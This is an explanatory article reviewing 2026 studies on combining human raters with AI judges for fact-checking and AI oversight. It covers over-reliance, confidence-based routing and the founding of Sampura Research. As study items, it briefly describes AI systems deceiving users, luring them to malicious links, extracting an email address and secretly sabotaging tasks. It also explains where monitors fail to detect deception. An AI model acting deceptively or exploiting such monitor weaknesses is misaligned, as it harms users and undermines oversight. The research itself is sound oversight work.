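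Two features of that experiment limit how far it contradicts the DeepMind result. Every participant saw the AI's verdict, so the experiment didn't test the effect of hiding it. Participants also chose between using the AI's verdict and doing more research, which is an easier way to express doubt than rating the claim. Explanations did change what people read, though. Without an explanation, 83% of participants opened all the evidence, compared with 55% to 57% with one. In the DeepMind experiment, raters who saw the AI's reasoning and verdicts over-relied on the AI even though they also had the evidence on screen.

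### Debate and bonuses

For the debate condition, Jain and colleagues showed raters two of the AI's reports side by side, one arguing that the sentence was accurate and the other that it was not. There were no rebuttals. Raters were 64.9% accurate, slightly but not significantly below raters without help. They did no better than unaided raters when the AI's usual verdict was right and no worse when it was wrong, so they may have ignored the reports.

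This is weak evidence against debate in general. Jain and colleagues had not trained the AI to argue for both sides, and raters had to read twice as much text as in the next longest condition. Earlier debate studies that found a benefit mostly hid information from the judge, whereas these raters could search the web. Si and colleagues also showed participants ChatGPT's arguments for and against each claim. These participants were much more accurate than those shown a one-sided explanation when that explanation was wrong (56% against 35%), but less accurate when it was right (73% against 87%). They were not significantly more accurate than people who read the passages.

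If over-reliance comes from a lack of effort, paying people to be accurate should reduce it, and earlier research had found this effect. Jain and colleagues offered some raters a bonus equal to their hourly pay if they completed at least six ratings and got at least 80% of them right. Accuracy rose from 67.3% to 68.9% without AI help and fell from 73.3% to 72.4% with evidence, but neither change was significant. Raters who saw the AI's reasoning and verdicts still did much worse than unaided raters when the AI was wrong.

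The bonus may have helped unaided raters on the sentences that the AI got wrong, which are also harder for people. They improved from about 61% to 67% on these sentences (p = .049), a borderline result among several tests. With bonuses, the advantage of evidence over no help also shrank to 3.5 points and was no longer significant, so motivated raters may be able to get some of the benefit that evidence provided in the main experiment on their own.

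### How much did assistance add to the total?

The second-wave experiments collected too few ratings per sentence for majority voting to help, so Jain and colleagues ran the evidence condition again with more ratings. Individual raters were 75.1% accurate on the 280 sentences, and the majority vote was 84.5% accurate. Replacing the AI's uncertain ratings with these votes produced the main result of 91.3%, which was significantly higher than the 89.3% from unassisted raters (p = .001).

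The two groups also differed in experience. The 89.3% came from the first wave, when the task was new to everyone. Anyone who had taken part before could join the repeat of the evidence condition, so some of its raters had already practised. Jain and colleagues limited the number of ratings per sentence to make the votes comparable, but they could not remove the effect of experience, which they acknowledge may have raised the repeat's result.

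In a third wave, Jain and colleagues tested raters from the same pool with and without help at the same time. Individual raters without help got 82.7% of the sentences right, up from 75.1% in the first wave. Practice is the likely reason, although the raters who kept coming back may also have been more capable or more interested.

| Whose ratings replaced the AI's at or below 0.62 | Total accuracy |
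|---|---|
| Nobody's (AI alone) | 87.7% |
| First wave, no help | 89.3% |
| Repeat of the evidence condition, open to earlier participants | 91.3% |
| Third wave, no help | 90.3% |
| Third wave, evidence | 90.5% |

Within the third wave, evidence added 0.2 percentage points, or about four sentences out of 1,918. This is the fairer comparison because both groups had practised, and it shows almost no benefit from assistance. Hybridization still helped, with unaided people who had some practice raising the AI's total by 2.6 points, more than they had in the first wave. The third wave had fewer ratings per sentence, which may be why neither of its totals reached 91.3%. All of these figures come from the same 1,918 sentences and the same AI ratings, so they show that the gain holds up with new human ratings, but not whether it would hold up on new sentences.

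Assistance without hybridization did not achieve complementarity either. People who rated every sentence with the AI's help did better than people without it, but they did not beat the AI alone. On sentences where the AI was more confident, showing raters its reasoning or verdict worked better than showing only evidence, presumably because the AI was usually right about those sentences. Jain and colleagues tried varying the help according to the AI's confidence, but this did not improve overall performance, because the AI's own ratings of the more confident sentences were better than those of the assisted raters.

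Practised raters were less accurate when they saw the fullest report. On the 280 sentences, individual accuracy was 74.1% without help and 70.0% with the AI's evidence, reasoning, verdicts and confidence (p = .004). In the second wave, the same display had left overall accuracy about the same, because raters gained about as much from right verdicts as they lost from wrong ones. Once raters could find more of the right answers by themselves, they had less to gain from the AI and just as many opportunities to be misled. Jain and colleagues therefore call complementarity a "moving target" and conclude that designers have to keep adapting the assistance as raters improve.

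## Does the approach work on other tasks and with newer models?

So far the approach has helped only slightly, and mainly on factual questions. Jain led two studies in 2026 that covered a wide range of tasks beyond fact-checking, including spotting deceptive AI behaviour. In both, people were right about many items that the AI got wrong, but the researchers found no reliable way to tell which items those were.

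### Four questions out of 952

In May 2026, Xu and colleagues published results on 1,886 questions from nine sources. Some tested knowledge, including graduate-level science and Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard questions from many disciplines. Others required finding facts on the web, answering questions about a long story, solving puzzles or judging whether an AI assistant was behaving suspiciously. The AI was GPT-5-mini, a small OpenAI model, and its final answer to each question was the most common of 20 attempts. Over 420 crowdworkers answered the same questions.

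The researchers dropped one source because the AI answered 98.3% of its questions correctly, which left people almost nothing to correct. They used 40% of the remaining questions to set the cutoffs and tested them on the other 952. On these, the human majority vote was right 49.9% of the time, the AI 68.9% and the best form of hybridization 69.3%.

The gain is four questions. Three came from FACTS Search, a set of web-search questions and the part of the test most like the original fact-checking task.

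The study was too small to distinguish such a gain from luck. Xu and colleagues had aimed for at least 1,500 items, enough for a 90% chance of detecting a gain like the 1.6-point one in the fact-checking experiments. The actual gain was a quarter of that size, and they estimated that they had a 5.4% chance of detecting it, barely above the test's 5% false-positive rate.

The crowdworkers could also use other AI tools to look things up, as long as they didn't rely on them entirely. Some of their answers may therefore share the AI's mistakes.

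### Why the gain was so small

People were right and the AI wrong on only 8.9% of items. Always siding with whichever was right would have raised accuracy to about 78%. Hybridization achieved less than a twentieth of that gain.

On the deception tasks, the AI's confidence did not help distinguish its right answers from its wrong ones. Xu and colleagues tested 39 ways of calculating confidence and measured how often a right answer got a higher score than a wrong one. Across the mixed set of tasks, the figure for the best method was about 81%. On the three deception datasets, every method scored near 50%, the same as random scores would. Calibration cannot fix this, because rescaling the scores doesn't move the right answers above the wrong ones.

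On other tasks, the questions the AI had low confidence on were mostly hard for people too. On the 122 test questions where the AI was least confident, it scored 37.7% and the majority vote of people scored 35.2%. But in the fact-checking experiments, people were clearly better than the AI on the items it was unsure about.

### Two candidate answers, or a list of subtasks

Xu and colleagues then tried two kinds of rater assistance on the low-confidence questions. In the first, raters saw the AI's two most likely answers, each with a short explanation. In the second, the AI split the question into subtasks, answered those it was confident about and left the rest to the rater. It then combined all the answers into one. The table gives the accuracy of individual answers.

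| Help | All 122 questions | AI right (46) | AI wrong (76) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 28.4% | 43.5% | 19.3% |
| Top two answers | 38.3% | 60.9% | 24.6% |
| Subtasks | 26.3% | 35.8% | 20.5% |

Showing raters the AI's top two answers raised their accuracy to the AI's level, mostly because they accepted its correct suggestions. The smaller rise on questions the AI got wrong was not significant. On those questions, raters still adopted a suggestion 61% of the time, which Xu and colleagues describe as over-reliance. But they did no worse there than raters without help, so the experiment doesn't show that the suggestions did harm. Hybridization with these raters again reached 69.3%, so the suggestions didn't improve the final result either.

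Xu and colleagues write in their introduction that both methods made people more accurate, but their results show a small overall drop in accuracy with subtasks. Splitting up the question helped with facts that people could look up one at a time, but it failed on all 17 deception items. In one, an AI tutor tried to get a user to click a malicious link during a conversation about gardening. The AI split the conversation into ten subtasks about matters such as weeds, groundcover and keeping cats away, but none about whether the tutor was behaving suspiciously.

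### Opportunity, risk and the oracle router

In October, *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety* (Shi, Christ and colleagues, 2026) reported a larger study of tasks closer to real oversight. Its 3,957 items came from eight datasets. Raters judged, for example, whether an AI's message was deceptive, whether a household robot should carry out an instruction, or which of two replies a user had preferred. The 416 raters worked either without help or with one of two kinds of assistance, and each item got three ratings under each condition.

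The AI models were Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3 Flash Preview. Both are well behind the strongest public models of December 2026, which include Claude Fable 5.2, GPT-6.2 Astra and Gemini 4. Models have improved fast enough for this gap to matter. GPT-5-mini correctly answered 19.3% of the Humanity's Last Exam questions used by Xu and colleagues. *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (Anthropic, 2026) reported 74.2% for Fable 5.2 with tools, but on a different selection of questions.

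Shi and colleagues define two quantities. Opportunity is the share of items on which people are right and the AI is wrong. Risk is the share on which people are wrong and the AI is right. For Sonnet and people working without help, the results were:

| | Sonnet right | Sonnet wrong |
|---|---|---|
| People right | 49.8% | 12.7% (opportunity) |
| People wrong | 15.5% (risk) | 22.0% |

Sonnet alone was right on 49.8 + 15.5 = 65.3% of items, and people alone on 62.5%. An oracle router, an imaginary selector that picks the right answer whenever either side has it, would reach

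65.3 + 12.7 = 78.0%.

A real router also sends people some items that Sonnet gets right and they get wrong. If it sent them a random half of the items, it would gain about 6.4 points from their corrections and lose about 7.8 from their mistakes, so it would score below Sonnet alone. To improve on Sonnet, it has to send people more items that they correct than items that they get wrong and Sonnet gets right.

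The oracle figure can make a second judge look more useful than it is. If every question had a yes-or-no answer and the second judge flipped a coin, the coin would be right on about half of Sonnet's errors. The oracle router would then reach 82.7%, which is higher than with people. No real router could achieve this, because nothing distinguishes the coin's correct answers from its wrong ones. Many of the items in this study offered only two choices, so some of the 12.7% may also be due to luck.

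The same doubt applies to another of the study's findings. On held-out items, an oracle router choosing between Sonnet and Gemini would reach 74.9%, while one choosing between people and either model would reach 78% to 79%. Shi and colleagues conclude that people add more information than a second AI does. That may be right, but people would also make different errors from the AI if they were guessing.

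The 12.7% figure applies to tasks chosen because they are still hard for AI. Shi and colleagues looked for datasets on which a screening model scored below 70%. They rejected datasets most often because AI already scored nearly perfectly. On one rejected test, for finding hidden backdoors in code, the AI scored 95.8%.

### What real routers achieved

Shi and colleagues tried three main rules for choosing between a human's answer and an AI's. One used the answer with the higher confidence, another used the human answer when the AI's confidence was below a cutoff, and the third used both confidence scores to predict which answer was more likely to be right. They applied these rules to 260 combinations of dataset, confidence score, calibration method and human–AI pairing. Even when they chose the rule that performed best on the test items for each combination, the average result was 0.3 points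 below whichever of the human or the AI did better alone.

This average is a harsh test because it can give a dataset with 58 test questions as much weight as one with 1,227, and because it compares the router with whichever source was better on each dataset. When Shi and colleagues pooled all 3,163 test questions, choosing between Sonnet and unassisted people by confidence scored 67.9%, compared with 67.0% for Sonnet alone and 64.6% for people alone. The 95% interval for the gain over Sonnet excluded zero, though they did not correct for the number of rules they tried.

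This result shows complementarity, but the gain is only a little over half the size of the original fact-checking gain. The net gain is about 29 questions, all of it from the two factual datasets, FACTS Search and a test of cultural knowledge. Gains and losses on the other six datasets cancelled out.

Other ways of routing did no better. One gave a language model written rules based on patterns Xu and colleagues had found, such as sending web searches to people and technical audits to AI. It averaged about one point below AI alone, which was not a significant difference. Routers that used the internal activity of a smaller model, Qwen 3.5 9B, did not consistently beat the better source. On the robot and deception tasks, a confidence rule and the written rules both missed the same roughly 59% of available human corrections, compared with 3% or 4% on the other datasets.

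### Assistance made people's mistakes more like the AI's

Shi and colleagues also revised both kinds of assistance. Raters now saw up to three candidate answers from Sonnet, in random order and without confidence scores. People's overall accuracy barely changed, going from 62.5% to 61.7%. Their accuracy rose by 7.3 points on items that Sonnet got right, but fell from 36.7% to 20.6% on items that Sonnet got wrong. The opportunity for people to correct Sonnet therefore shrank from 12.7% of all items to about 7%.

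This is over-reliance in the full sense, unlike the result with two answers. In one conversation, an assistant told a user that their "demographic trend" made an eating disorder less likely, which presumed the user was male. When asked about the user's gender, it replied that it had no information. All three unassisted raters correctly called the reply deceptive. Sonnet's suggestions included an argument for each side, and two of the three raters who saw them decided the reply was honest. Across the dataset of deceptive messages, when Sonnet's top answer was wrong but another candidate was right, raters who chose from the list picked the right one only 11% of the time.

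The comparison has weaknesses. Shi and colleagues collected data for each condition separately and have no record of assigning raters at random, so the groups may have differed. Sonnet also used web search when answering the factual questions alone but not when writing its suggestions, which may explain much of the 26-point fall in people's accuracy on FACTS Search.

This time, subtasks from Gemini raised overall accuracy to 64.5%, but accuracy on the cases Gemini got wrong fell from 36.2% to 21.8%. The complete failure on deception tasks did not recur. On transcripts of AI agents that might be secretly sabotaging a task, people scored 71.7% with subtasks and about 61% without, but Gemini alone also scored 71.7%. On cultural questions, Gemini had already filled in 96% of the subtasks, so raters were mostly reviewing its answers.

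The drop in accuracy with assistance is clearest in the robot tasks. People judged 89.7% of the detailed unsafe plans correctly without help, 81.2% with candidate answers, and 84.9% with subtasks.

Neither study tested showing people only the evidence, the one form of help that had looked promising in the fact-checking experiments. Shi and colleagues call it a good starting point for future work.

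### Where people still judge better

People's corrections can't all be lucky guesses, because they follow patterns, most clearly in social judgment and caution. In Xu and colleagues' study, people were better at noticing when an assistant was manoeuvring a user into handing over a researcher's email address, while the AI was better at spotting suspicious links and code. Shi and colleagues found that people correctly refused 48 unsafe household tasks that Sonnet would have accepted, while Sonnet correctly refused only two that people accepted.

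Some of this difference may reflect caution rather than skill. People also refused 15 safe tasks that Sonnet accepted, while Sonnet refused only one that people accepted. On reports of insider trading, Sonnet raised more false alarms. It called 31 honest messages deceptive that people judged correctly, while people did this with only two that Sonnet judged correctly. But Sonnet also caught four deceptive messages that people missed.

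Developers may be able to match other human advantages without involving people. On the cultural questions, people did much better than Sonnet when it marked several answers as true. Almost all of those questions had only one true answer, so a developer could probably fix many of these errors by telling Sonnet to choose one.

People have a clearer advantage in judging research. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) tested models on 92 pairs of AI safety proposals. The best model agreed with experts' choices 60% of the time, compared with an estimated 77% for people. Sarah Wang repeated the test in November in *GPT-6.2 Astra scores below chance on TASTE...* (2026). Two newer models scored near chance and one scored below it, so stronger models had not closed the gap.

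With only 92 pairs, a model that guessed would often score five points above or below 50%. The golden labels are experts' opinions, and other people with similar training may be more likely to share them. Still, the result suggests looking for complementarity in expert work. Both larger studies used crowdworkers, and Xu and colleagues acknowledge that experts might have done much better on the science questions.

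### Sampura Research

Both studies began as projects in SPAR, a mentorship programme for AI safety research. When Rishub Jain requested extra money for the second project, he gave the first project's budget as $18,000, including $2,000 of his own. Jain left Google DeepMind in May 2026. He and Joshua Jacob, another former Google employee, co-founded Sampura Research, and both are senior authors on the October study.

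It is unclear whether DeepMind is still working on complementarity. Jain had left its safety team before he left the company, and neither 2026 study lists DeepMind as an author affiliation.

Sampura plans to spend its first six months on better "judges", meaning people, AI systems or combinations of the two that assess an AI's behaviour in a conversation or a longer task. A hybrid judge might refer a case to a person when its AI component has low confidence. A public leaderboard will compare hybrid judges with people and AI working alone. After that, the founders want to prepare the best judges for use in training, evaluating and monitoring leading models. They accept that the best judges may turn out to be AI systems working without people.

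Sampura Research has an $11 million grant from the philanthropic funder Coefficient Giving, with $7 million for the first year and $4 million pledged, according to its job advertisement *Founding Member of Technical Staff*. The Bloomberg story carried by Deccan Chronicle instead reports $6.5 million raised and $4.2 million pledged.

Sarah Myers West, co-executive director of the AI Now Institute, a policy research centre, objects to the reliance on general benchmarks. She points out that regulators test a drug for a particular illness, dose and type of patient rather than approving it as safe for everything, and she wants AI evaluations tied to specific uses in the same way. Shi and colleagues' results give her some support, because their overall average hid large differences between tasks. Candidate answers raised people's accuracy by over 30 points on questions about when to treat groups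 of people differently and lowered it by 26 on FACTS Search.

Forum readers who responded to Sampura's launch raised the related problem that reasonable people may disagree about the right verdict on matters the nonprofit wants to cover, such as cultural bias and dependence on AI companions. The same problem had already arisen in the October study. Its golden label for the better of two replies was the choice of the person who had been in the conversation. Raters didn't see the earlier messages, so a rater who disagreed with the label had not necessarily judged badly.

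Readers also asked how Sampura would avoid optimising its judges for a flawed measure, and whether better judges would help safety more than they help AI companies build more capable models. Sampura wants its methods to work on ordinary capability tasks too, so the same judges could provide training signals for both safety and capabilities.
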